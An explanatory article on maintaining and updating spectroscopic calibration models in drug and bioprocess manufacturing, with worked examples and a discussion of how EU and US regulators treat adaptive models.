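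| Cause | Reading on reference tablet | HPLC on production tablets | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film on the probe window | 102% | 100% | Clean the window |
| New lot of filler | 100% | 100% | Extend the model to the new lot |
| Too much drug from the feeder | 100% | 102% | Correct the feeder and keep the model |

In the first case, engineers could leave the film in place and subtract 2 points in software, but the readings would be right only until somebody cleaned the window. After that, a blend at 106% would read 104% and be accepted, although the limit is 105%. Software also can't recover a signal that never reached the detector. Zhuo and colleagues similarly write that computation does not overcome the physical limits of an instrument. A lasting change, such as a new type of lamp, does call for a correction.

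The new filler is harmless, but it makes the model's readings 2 points too high. Subtracting 2 points from every reading would correct the results for the new lot but make those for any remaining powder from the old lot 2 points too low. The training data needs to include spectra from the new lot so that the model can handle both.

In the third case, the alarm is correct. Retraining on correct HPLC values would leave the reading at 102%, the true value. But if a developer assumed that the line was still on target and labeled the new spectra "100%", the retrained model would hide the feeder fault. Adding the new spectra to the reference set for T² would also hide it, because strong blends would no longer look unusual.

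Causes can also overlap. If the reference tablet reads 101% and HPLC also gives 101%, the film accounts for one percentage point and the feeder for the other, so the plant has to fix both.

### Bias and slope correction

The smallest change leaves the model as it is and adjusts its output:

corrected estimate = a + b × estimate

A bias correction changes only a, and a handful of samples with reference values may be enough. A slope correction also changes b, which takes samples that differ in drug content. If the errors have a standard deviation σ, the standard error of the slope is roughly

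σ ÷ √[ Σ (content − average content)² ]

With σ = 0.7 points, three tablets at 99, 100 and 101% give a standard error of 0.5 for the slope, which is too large to be useful when the slope should be about 1. Three tablets at 90, 100 and 110% reduce the standard error to 0.05. Ordinary production stays close to target, so it provides very little information about the slope.

This correction suits an error that is the same for every sample or grows steadily with the estimate. It fails when the error depends on something else. If a model overestimates moist tablets by 4 points and is correct for dry ones, the average error in an equal mix is 2 points. Subtracting 2 from every estimate leaves the moist tablets 2 points too high and makes the dry ones 2 points too low.

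### Calibration transfer between instruments

When a plant replaces a spectrometer, an engineer can measure the same samples on both instruments and calculate how to convert new spectra into the old instrument's terms. Suppose that at one wavelength two samples read 0.40 and 0.60 on the old instrument and 0.42 and 0.64 on the new one. The conversion is

old reading = 0.40 + (0.20 ÷ 0.22) × (new reading − 0.42)

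More complete versions use several neighbouring wavelengths for each conversion, which also corrects for shifted peaks. The transfer samples need no new HPLC values, because they serve only to link the instruments, but they must not change between the two measurements. If a tablet absorbs water between measurements, the conversion will correct for the added water as if it were a difference between instruments. The conversion can also fail for a material that none of the transfer samples contained, and any fault in the old calibration remains.

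A living culture changes too quickly for anyone to carry a sample from one process to another. Schini, El Radi and colleagues (2026), in *Innovative methodology for flexible monitoring of various bioprocesses*, instead used an algorithm called dynamic orthogonal projection to modify Raman data from one process with spectra from a second process that had no model of its own. The processes differed in culture mode, cell line, medium, analyser and settings. Methods of this type estimate how the two sets of spectra differ, remove that pattern from the stored spectra and refit the model so that it no longer responds to the pattern.

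The earlier two-wavelength model illustrates the weakness. The film on the window had the same pattern as the drug, so removing the film's pattern would also have removed the drug's signal. A new medium ingredient whose peaks coincide with those of glucose would cause the same problem.

### Adding new samples to the calibration set

A developer can also refit the model on the old samples and some new ones. This can correct for a new filler if the spectra differ in a way the model can use. If they don't, a few new samples have almost no effect. For example, if the model predicts 495 old samples correctly and five samples from a new lot 2 points too high, the best single correction for all 500 is 2 × 5 ÷ 500 = 0.02 points. The developer can give each new sample a hundred times the weight, but an error in one of their HPLC values then also counts a hundred times.

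Updating a model can take a lot of laboratory work. *Robustness of calibration model for prediction of lignin content in different batches* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used NIR spectra to estimate lignin, a woody substance that spoils the texture of pears. The first model did poorly on three batches bought three to seven months later. The researchers updated it with 40% of the pears from each new batch and tested it on the rest. The new coefficients had to fit the new pears while staying correlated with the old coefficients, so the update did not need the old spectra.

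| Batch | New pears in the update | RMSEP (mg/g) | Standard deviation of lignin in the test pears | RMSEP ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original model | none | 0.624 | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| B | 48 | 0.614 | 1.07 | 0.57 |
| C | 42 | 0.383 | 1.12 | 0.34 |
| D | 51 | 0.309 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

For batches C and D, the table shows the sequential version, in which each update started from the previous one. The error on batch D is half that on batch A, but lignin content also varied only half as much among the pears in batch D. Relative to that variation, the updated models matched the original performance on batches B and D and exceeded it only on C. Wu and colleagues tested each updated model only on its newest batch, so it is unclear whether it still worked on the earlier ones.

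### Just-in-time learning

Just-in-time learning replaces the single calibration with a library of past samples. For each new spectrum, the software finds the most similar stored spectra, fits a local model to them, uses it for one estimate and then discards it. The library must be varied and include a reference value for every spectrum. The method can fit curved relations that a single linear model misses, and it can use new laboratory results as soon as they arrive.

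In *Spectroscopic model calibration in biomanufacturing using just-in-time learning* (2019), Tulsyan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues tested the method at Amgen on a cell line with no earlier runs. Their library began with 469 samples from two experiments with other cell lines, media and operating conditions. A Raman probe in a laboratory bioreactor recorded a spectrum about every 15 minutes, and an automatic analyser could measure glucose every six hours. Each local model used 100 samples, always including the latest one from the current culture.

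The root-mean-square error was 13.83 when the software added each new glucose measurement to the library and 68.86 when the library was fixed. The paper gives no unit for these figures, so the useful result is their ratio, about five to one. Both versions selected similar past samples, so the difference shows the value of fresh measurements more than that of the selection. Tulsyan and colleagues give no figures for a PLS model refitted on the same measurements, or for repeating the analyser's last value until the next one. Without those baselines, it is hard to judge how much of the improvement required just-in-time learning.

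*Automatic Calibration and Automatic Maintenance of Raman Spectroscopic Models for Real-Time Predictions* (2022), a patent application for this type of method, explains why a new sample can have almost no effect. The local model is a Gaussian process, which gives more influence to training samples that resemble the new spectrum. In simplified form,

similarity = exp(−d² ÷ 2L²)

where d is the distance between two spectra and L is a length that the software fits. At d = 0.5L the similarity is 0.88, and at d = 4L it is only 0.0003. After an abrupt change in the glucose target, the latest laboratory sample may be that far from the current spectrum. Forcing it into the training set then barely changes the estimate. The inventors' remedy is a second term for the time t since the sample:

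similarity = exp(−d² ÷ 2L²) + exp(−t² ÷ 2T²)

where T is a fitted time. With both terms weighted equally, a sample taken one T ago scores at least 0.61, however different its spectrum. The inventors also prefer to keep old samples, because dropping the oldest each time can lose relevant information. A culture of two or three weeks adds so few samples that the library stays manageable.

A Gaussian process also gives a 95% interval around each estimate. When the interval is wider than a set limit, the software can request a laboratory measurement, and a controller can ignore the estimate in the meantime. In an example with a glucose target of 3 g/L, the predictions were generally close to the analyser's values. But the interval depends mainly on how many similar spectra are in the library, so after a concept shift it can stay narrow while the estimate is wrong, and the software will not request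 a measurement. The old samples will also outweigh the new ones, as in the example with 500 tablets.

Later work supports the method for unfamiliar cultures, with limits. Peng and colleagues compared approaches on simulated, CSL and AstraZeneca data and found that training once on all past batches worked well when the batches were alike. Just-in-time learning and online learning, which adjusts the model's parameters after each new result, adapted better to new configurations. The team also suggests combining Raman estimates with earlier laboratory values, because a spectrum shows only the present state and the earlier values show the trend.

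Peng, Khuat and colleagues (2026), in *Multipath Adaptive Gated Bottleneck Latent ODE with Raman Data Fusion*, forecast the rest of a two-week culture from its first three days. Some cultures had nearly the same lactate curve at first but then diverged sharply, so an average of the most similar runs would describe none of them. Their software sorts the similar runs into groups, adjusts a copy of the model to each group and produces several forecasts, each with a confidence score. On 38 development-scale runs in 5-litre tanks under 14 conditions, the version that also used Raman estimates beat a single general model on eight of nine quantities. Forecasting these quantities is harder than estimating their present values.

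### Full retraining

Full retraining means reconsidering every choice, including the wavelengths, preprocessing and model type. It needs the most data, with enough independent batches to train and tune the new model and others to test it. But it can repair faults that the smaller methods leave in place, such as a calibration that responds to the filler instead of the drug. It can't supply information missing from the inputs, so it would not help with the slow-dissolving binder.

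The main risk of retraining is unintended differences between the new model and the old one. Staff may have learned over years of use how the old model behaves with an ageing lamp or in a wet summer, and that experience does not apply to a model with different coefficients. A plant should therefore try smaller repairs before retraining if they address the diagnosed problem.

### Model maintenance in commercial production

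Wise and Roginski, in *Model maintenance*, call this upkeep an unrecognised cost of process measurement. Both work for Eigenvector Research, a software firm, but Healthcare Packaging also quotes Krogmeier of Vertex, a manufacturer, as saying that "the model always needs maintenance".

*Process Analytical Technology (PAT) Model Lifecycle Management* contains some of the few available figures, from Vertex's production of Trikafta. Production began in mid-2019 with three sets of NIR models. By March 2023, Vertex had updated two of them and was still using the original version of the third, which amounts to at least two updates in about 11 years of combined use. Vertex gives reasons for two updates. One corrected the newly installed model that wrongly flagged good samples, and it took five weeks to redevelop, validate and put into use. The other followed a transfer to a contract manufacturer.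 The calibration set did not cover that manufacturer's equipment, so Vertex added samples from both lines.

A typical update can take up to two months. Vertex can schedule some updates in advance, for example when it brings in a new supplier or site. It also runs a parallel test of the models in use every year. During an unplanned update, the plant needs another way to judge the blend, and the feeder weights already provide one on this line.

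For another tablet, Vertex removed the NIR model. *Process Control of Drug Product Continuous Manufacturing Operations* (Medendorp, Shapally and colleagues, 2020) describes a calibration set with 8 lots of one drug, 11 lots of a second and 3 to 9 lots of each of seven excipients. The set covered four production lines, three spectrometers, and several rounds of lamp changes and other servicing. Some of the added variety made the model less accurate at measuring the drugs.

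Even with this breadth, Vertex had to assess the model whenever it approved a new supplier or changed the process, and update the measurement software after each service of the spectrometer. It also had to compare the model with the laboratory method every year and after certain events. The company replaced the NIR check with separate weight measurements of the granules that contain the drugs and the powder that the line adds to them. Over ten batches, both methods measured the drug content within 2% of target and agreed with each other to within 2%. The NIR results varied more because changes in material and process also affected them.

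Weighing works only if the powder is well mixed, which Medendorp and colleagues checked with HPLC. Weighing also doesn't measure moisture separately. When they calculated the effect of extreme moisture and dosing errors, drug content stayed within 5% of target in all but one scenario. Replacing the model seems reasonable for this product, though the plant gave up a direct chemical measurement to reduce maintenance.

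These accounts come from one company's staff and describe models that the company maintained carefully. No public record appears to compare update policies in commercial drug production, such as retraining every year and retraining only after an alarm, so the best interval between updates is unknown.

### How an update can do harm

A correction based on too few batches can add more error than it removes. Suppose a model has a true bias B, and the average error varies from batch to batch with standard deviation s. An engineer estimates the bias from n batches and subtracts it. The correction replaces a squared bias of B² with an expected squared error of s²/n, so it helps on average only if

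B² > s² ÷ n

With s = 1 point, a correction from a single batch adds more error than it removes for any bias below 1 point. With four batches, this threshold falls to 0.5 points, but extra tablets from the same batch barely lower it.

Errors in the reference method pass into the model. If a chemist prepares an HPLC standard 1% too weak, every result comes out about 1% too high. After retraining on those results, the model's predictions match the laboratory's results and the control chart of errors looks excellent, although the predictions and results are both wrong. Repeating the measurements with a fresh standard would reveal this. In cell cultures, the spectrum and the laboratory sample can also be taken at different times. Peng and colleagues had to match the two for all the CSL data. If a feed raised glucose by 2 g/L between a spectrum and its matched sample, the label would be wrong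 by that amount.

A model that adapts to new conditions can lose accuracy on old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Zhao, Yang and Wang (2026) present one way to limit it in *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series*. Their study comes from the steel industry, where sintering plants heat fine iron ore until it forms lumps, and laboratory results on quality arrive late. They use MMD to detect a change in the inputs and adjust a neural network before it makes its next prediction. They mix stored past data into each adjustment to protect what the network learned earlier, and correct the network again when the laboratory results arrive. They report better accuracy than the methods they compared it with, on real sintering data and a public benchmark.

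The way models are updated in ore sintering is a poor guide for a drug plant. A change in the inputs does not show how the correct outputs have changed, so adjusting a model before laboratory results arrive can shift its predictions in the wrong direction. The sintering researchers themselves warn that errors can build up when a model trains on its own predictions in place of missing laboratory results. A drug plant can usually hold the product until those results arrive.

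A model that helps control a process also affects the data later used to retrain it. *Advanced glucose control strategies leveraging Raman spectroscopy* describes a glucose model built from five cultures sampled twice a day for 14 days. The researchers included one culture that had grown poorly to make the model more robust, then used the model to hold glucose at a set point. Suppose glucose varied with a standard deviation of 2 g/L in the calibration runs but only 0.2 g/L under control. The same number of samples from the controlled runs would give a slope with ten times the standard error. A model retrained only on those runs might be badly wrong if the pump failed and glucose fell, so the developer should keep the older, more varied runs in the training data.

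Rejected material causes a similar problem. If a tablet line diverts every tablet the model predicts is above 105% and the laboratory tests only accepted tablets, wrongly rejected tablets never enter the training data. Each retrained model can then repeat the mistake. Sending a random sample of diverted tablets to the laboratory would prevent this.

### Comparing the old and new models

The old and new models should be tested on the same samples, including some from conditions the old model already handled. An overall performance figure is not enough to compare them.

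| Test samples | Share of production | RMSEP, old model | RMSEP, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained samples, old filler | 70% | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Fresh samples, new filler | 30% | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | 100% | 1.24 | 1.10 |

The new model performs better overall but clearly worse on the old filler, which still makes up most of production. The plant could keep the old model for old-filler lots until they run out, or add more old-filler samples and refit. The team should decide how much worse a new model may perform in each subgroup before seeing the results, so that it doesn't choose a rule to suit them.

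The retained samples must not have been used to train or tune either model. Tablets age, so it is safer to keep their original spectra and reference values than to measure them again years later. But if the plant has permanently replaced its spectrometer, the team has to convert the old spectra to match the new instrument or give them less weight. Old production spectra without laboratory values are also useful for finding where the two models disagree, although they can't show which model is right.

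The fresh samples should come from whole batches made after the developer has fixed the new model. Because both models are tested on the same batches, the team can compare their errors batch by batch, which removes the differences that affect both equally. If the models were equally good and the batches independent, the new one would have the smaller error in at least 10 of 12 batches only about 2% of the time. A smaller error in 10 batches is therefore fairly strong evidence of an improvement, though the team should also check that the new model was only slightly worse in the other two.

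Before the switch, both models should run in parallel on the live line. Decisions should still be based on the old model or laboratory results, and only on laboratory results if the old model is already known to be wrong. The ten-batch comparison of NIR and weighing at Vertex is a good example because it also used HPLC as an independent reference. HPLC should cover the tablets on which the two models differ most and some chosen at random, because the models may share an error. The parallel run should include a change of lot and a service of the instrument, and the plant should keep the old version ready in case the new one fails after the switch.

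## Whether a validated model may change during use

When a plant replaces one fixed model with another, someone compares the two and decides whether to switch. An adaptive model updates its own parameters as laboratory results arrive, without anyone making that decision. Regulators and industry associations disagree about whether such a model should ever be used to assess the quality of a medicine.

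### Four arrangements on one tablet line

In a hypothetical example, a tablet line uses a near-infrared (NIR) model that passed its tests in January. In June, a new lot of filler makes the model's readings 2 points too high. The company's response depends on how it is allowed to change the model.

| Arrangement | Response to the new filler | Evidence behind a batch released in July |
|---|---|---|
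| Static, never updated | None, so readings stay 2 points high until staff withdraw the model | Tests of exactly this model, but none with the new filler |
| Static, updated under change control | Staff refit the model, test it and approve version 2, while the laboratory judges each batch | Tests of exactly this version, including the new filler |
| Updated within limits approved in advance | The same, using a method and pass marks that the regulator has already accepted | The same, with pass marks that predate the problem |
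| Adaptive | Software corrects the model after each HPLC result | Tests of the updating rule and of earlier versions, but not of July's parameters |

If a model is never updated, its coefficients stay the same, but its accuracy can still change. Approving limits on changes in advance can shorten the wait for a regulator, but it does not reduce the testing required. Each version stays fixed until the next one replaces it.

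Suppose the adaptive software corrects its estimate by half of the latest difference from HPLC. The 2-point error shrinks to 1 point after the first result, 0.5 after the second and 0.25 after the third, without anyone ordering an update. But the software also responds to random variation. If individual differences are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the correction will vary with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points even when nothing has drifted. Correcting by a tenth of the difference reduces this to 0.16 points, but about 1.5 points of the original error then remain after three results. A company can test this rule on past data before using it, but it can't test in advance each correction the software will make during production.

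### What draft Annex 22 allows

The PIC/S draft annex covers only static models with deterministic output, so identical inputs always give identical outputs. Models that learn continuously and automatically "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those with a direct impact on patients, products or data. The same restriction applies to models with probabilistic output, generative AI and large language models.

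A deterministic model can still output probabilities. A classifier that gives a vial a 93% probability of being cracked is deterministic if the same image always produces 93%. A neural network trained from a random seed is also deterministic, as long as nothing random remains after training.

Just-in-time learning is harder to classify as static or adaptive because the software fits new coefficients for each spectrum. If the library of stored samples is fixed, the software always selects the same samples for a given spectrum and produces the same estimate. The method clearly adapts during use if the library grows after every glucose measurement. In Amgen's test, estimates made with the growing library had about a fifth of the error of those made with the fixed one, so the draft would exclude the more accurate version from critical uses.

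Clause 10.1 requires a company to put the tested model, the system that runs it and the whole process under change control before deployment. The company must document every later change to any of these, evaluate whether the model needs retesting, and fully justify any decision not to retest. The clause therefore applies even when the model itself stays the same, for example when a technician installs a different type of lamp.

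The draft clause also covers changes to the "physical objects" that a model uses as input. Read literally, this could include every new lot of filler. A more workable reading would treat lots within the tested range as routine and a new supplier as a change, but the draft doesn't specify which differences count as changes. ISPE asked for a shorter clause that states the requirement without describing how to meet it.

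Under clause 10.2, a company must place the model under configuration control and use effective measures to detect unauthorised changes. One simple measure is a checksum, a short code calculated from the model file. If the checksum calculated before a batch differs from the approved one, the file has changed. An adaptive model would fail this check after its first update, so the company would need another way to tell a legitimate update from tampering.

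Neither clause prevents a company from running an adaptive model in the background. If nobody uses its output to make decisions about the product, the model has no direct effect on quality, and the company can compare its estimates with those of the approved model.

### When the annex may become final

The public consultation ran from 10 July to 7 October 2025, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026). Responses suggested support for allowing generative AI and large language models in medicines manufacturing. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, which announces an expert workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, says the agency was still considering what this meant for the draft.

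The questions for the workshop show that the exclusion of adaptive models is open to revision. EMA asked how the annex could accommodate these models, how companies should validate them and how safeguards could stay effective while a model changes. It also asked whether adaptive models would remain unsuitable for some critical decisions whatever the safeguards. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigns the topic on adaptive models to a speaker from EFPIA, the European association of research-based drug makers, and the topic on validation and lifecycle management to a speaker from ISPE.

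EMA expected the workshop to produce a report. Scilife, a software vendor, notes that the workshop did not amend the 2025 draft, and *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), an overview by another vendor, IntuitionLabs, found no adopted text as of August. The latest official publication date is early 2027, moved from the end of 2026, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a 16 June meeting. That meeting took place before the workshop, so the date may change again.

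### Reporting model changes in the United States

FDA has not proposed a comparable exclusion. *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, argues that the existing GMP rules in 21 CFR parts 210 and 211 are flexible enough for AI and that "regulatory silence is not a prohibition".

21 CFR 314.70 governs how companies report manufacturing changes to approved drugs, and 21 CFR 601.12 does the same for biological products. The reporting requirement depends on how likely the change is to harm the product's quality. For a major change, the company needs FDA's approval before it distributes product made with the change. For a moderate change, it files a supplement and usually waits 30 days before distributing the product, although some moderate changes can take effect as soon as FDA receives the supplement. The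 company describes minor changes in an annual report.

Neither regulation has a category for a retrained model. ICH's *Points to Consider* classifies models as low, medium or high impact according to their effect on product quality. BIO (2023), a biotechnology trade association, told FDA that the definition of a medium-impact model is unclear and could cause confusion about filing categories after approval. It asked for worked examples, including models used in process control.

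FDA's 2023 discussion paper explains that companies currently adapt their models through change control within their quality systems. *FDA Paper on Artificial Intelligence in the Manufacture of Medicines* reports that if a model changes by itself, it may be unclear when the company has to notify the agency. For example, if a glucose model updated twice a day in a 14-day culture, and every update needed a supplement and a 30-day wait, the company would file 28 supplements per culture, and the culture would end before any of the updates could take effect.

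Another difficulty in the same discussion paper is product comparability, meaning evidence that a product is equivalent before and after a manufacturing change. Oxford Global's *FDA Publishes Paper Asking Manufacturers for Feedback on AI and Regulation* quotes FDA as saying that companies may need clarity on comparability when an AI model changes the manufacturing conditions, especially for biological products. For example, an adaptive model that gradually raised the glucose level in a culture could alter the sugars attached to the protein, even if each increase was too small to look like a process change.

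The discussion paper asked for comments and set no rules. FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI goes further by asking companies to maintain a model over its lifetime, with performance measures, a monitoring schedule and triggers for retesting that reflect the model's risk. Arnold & Porter still called it a draft in March 2026, and EMA (2026) also refers to "FDA draft guidance" in notes of a 2 June meeting with industry. A separate FDA draft from January 2025, on controlling material during production, covers process models in commercial control strategies but not those used only in development.

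In April 2026, FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which had used AI to write procedures, product specifications and batch records without adequate review by its quality unit, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*. The letter provides no evidence about drift. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) points out that FDA's broad wording, which requires a person to clear "any output" of an AI agent, leaves open how much review is enough. Applying this requirement literally to an NIR probe that produces 900 estimates an hour would be unworkable, but the letter did not concern such a model.

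### Agreeing on future changes in advance

ICH's Q12 guideline, adopted in 2019, describes the post-approval change management protocol (PACMP), a tool for the third arrangement in the table. First, the company writes a protocol describing a future change, the tests it will run and the results it must achieve, and the regulator approves it. The company then makes the change, runs the tests and reports the results, usually in a lower reporting category than the change would otherwise need. If the results miss the criteria, the company can't use the protocol to make the change. In the US, 21 CFR 314.70 allows similar protocols.

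For the invented tablet line, a protocol might cover new lots of filler from approved suppliers. It could fix the wavelengths and the PLS method. It could also require tests on 12 new batches, with an RMSEP below 1 point overall and no serious loss of accuracy on the old filler. This protocol would allow adding spectra from the June lot but not switching to a neural network.

Q12 also introduces established conditions, the details in an application that a company can't change without telling the regulator. If these specified a model's purpose and required accuracy but not its coefficients, the company could refit the model under its own quality system. How far companies can use established conditions depends on regional law. EMA's NIR addendum allows similar flexibility on a smaller scale, letting a company change the number of scans within a range it has already tested.

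IFPMA suggests that PACMPs with predefined performance criteria may come to be used for models that learn autonomously. This would go well beyond an ordinary protocol, which requires a test before each change takes full effect. For an adaptive model, regulators would have to approve the updating rule without knowing which versions of the model it would produce. A protocol for occasional static updates is much easier to write.

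In January 2026, EMA and FDA jointly published ten principles of good AI practice. Infor.pl's Polish summary, *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków*, lists life-cycle management as the ninth and describes the principles as a non-binding framework that extends to production. IFPMA notes that they do not specifically address GMP. The principles therefore support monitoring and maintenance in general but don't settle whether a model may update itself. The two agencies are preparing a shared glossary of about 50 AI terms. EMA's June minutes mention proposals for an ICH guideline on AI but give priority to European guidance.

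These documents carry very different legal weight.

| Status | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | GMP legislation and the rules on variations to a marketing authorisation | 21 CFR parts 210 and 211, 314.70 and 601.12 |
| Guidance in use | Existing GMP guide, NIR guideline, ICH Q12 | NIR guidance, ICH Q12 |
| Joint principles, not binding | January 2026 principles | January 2026 principles |
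| Draft | Annex 22 | Both January 2025 guidance documents |
| Request for comments | None listed here | 2023 discussion paper |

Sources disagree on the legal status of a final Annex 22. IntuitionLabs describes the EU's GMP guide as guidance and places the binding duties in the underlying legislation, while IFPMA counts the annexes as regulation. The difference may be small for a manufacturer, since inspectors use the guide to judge whether a plant complies with the law. The annex's ban on adaptive models is only a proposal until the annex becomes final.

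### The case for keeping the model fixed

If a patient complains in November about a tablet made in July, investigators with a static model can look up the version number, run the stored spectra through the same file and get the same estimates. They can also retrieve that version's test results. Any bound those tests put on the error rate applies to the model used to assess the tablet, provided that conditions in July resembled those in the tests.

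Traceability alone does not require a static model. A linear model with 3,325 coefficients takes up about 27 kilobytes, so saving all 28 versions from a two-week culture would need less than a megabyte and would let software reproduce every estimate. However, none of these versions was tested before use. Investigators can use a log to find which parameters were wrong, but only after the product has been made.

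Adaptation can also hide a laboratory mistake. In the earlier example, a weak HPLC standard raises every laboratory result by about 1 point. With a static model, the gap between model and laboratory stays visible on the control chart. Software that corrects half of the remaining gap after each laboratory result reduces it to about an eighth of a point after three results. The chart then looks normal, but a controller that relies on the model holds the blend almost 1 point below target. Running a frozen copy of the model alongside the adaptive one would keep the gap visible, but someone would still have to decide which model is right.

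For regulators, the main benefit of a fixed model is a checkpoint between new data and decisions about a medicine. At that checkpoint, staff can reject a faulty reference value, notice that the feeder caused the alarm, or find that an update has made the model worse on old filler.

### The case for letting it adapt

The associations mainly cite innovation and flexibility. ISPE asked PIC/S to state its expectations for dynamic models, with controls that depend on the risk, instead of excluding them. ISPE also wants to leave room for future technologies such as "appropriately self-validating models", while considering where a person should intervene. IFPMA calls the draft very prescriptive and restrictive, and describes autonomous learning as a potential strength of AI.

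In *Application of AI in a GMP / Manufacturing environment* (2024), published before the draft Annex 22, EFPIA argued that existing risk assessment, validation, change control and periodic retesting already provide a sound framework for AI. It mentioned extra considerations for fully automated applications that learn within a "quantifiable optimization range", an idea similar to limits approved in advance. PDA, an association for makers of injectable and other medicines, filed its own comments on the draft on 3 October 2025.

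Drift is a better argument than innovation for letting a validated model change during use. A static model can be fully documented and correctly installed but still make wrong predictions. The CSL glucose model became inaccurate on the two later runs, where methods that kept learning performed better. A typical update at Vertex can take two months, and four two-week cultures could finish in that time with either the outdated model or no model.

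The work required for each update also affects whether companies update a model. A team that has to redevelop, document and retest a model to remove a 0.5-point bias may reasonably leave the bias uncorrected. Several such decisions can leave a model much less accurate than the laboratory data would allow, even though each one complied with change control.

On a mature tablet line, however, updating a model may take relatively little time. For Vertex's Trikafta models, two updates of two months each would take about 3% of their combined 11 years of use, though this figure may not apply to a smaller manufacturer.

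### Where the evidence points

The dispute is partly about where to draw the line between critical and non-critical uses. ISPE objects that risk is not binary and that the draft doesn't define "direct impact". It recommends building on ICH's three levels of model impact and considering a graded scheme like FDA's. The objection is sound because an adaptive glucose estimate that an analyser checks every six hours can do less harm than one that runs unchecked for two weeks. The draft would exclude both if they control the feed. A graded scheme would still need a strict test of whether the check is independent of the model.

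A harder disagreement is whether testing an updating rule can replace testing each version of the model. A company could test the rule by replaying data from past cultures from start to finish, giving the software each laboratory result only when it would have arrived. Each culture would count as one trial, however many updates it contained. Even if the rule stayed within its limits in all 34 of the earlier CSL runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 8%, and higher in practice because some runs were closely related. The replays should also include deliberate faults, such as a weak HPLC standard or a mislabelled sample, because good laboratory data would not show how the rule responds to bad data.

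Published comparisons of adaptive and static models mostly report average error. They don't show how often an adaptive model would accept a faulty reference value, hide a process fault or release a bad batch, which are the failures the draft annex would guard against.

Batch length also matters. A manufacturer can freeze a tablet line's model at the start of each batch, collect HPLC results during production, and test an updated version before the next batch. With a protocol approved in advance, this would provide much of the benefit of adaptation, and every batch would still use a tested model. PIC/S could accept this under the present draft, provided a person controls each change.

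Freezing the model for a whole batch is less useful in a cell culture, because a correction made on day three can affect the next eleven days. If the correction is held until the next run, the process may have changed again by then. If EMA makes an exception for adaptive models, the case for it is strongest in cell culture. The company could limit how far the adaptive model's estimate may move from that of the last tested version, and have the pump follow the analyser whenever its reading differs from the model's estimate by more than a set amount. Before requesting an exception, the company could run the adaptive model in the background for a year and record each time it would have fed the culture differently.
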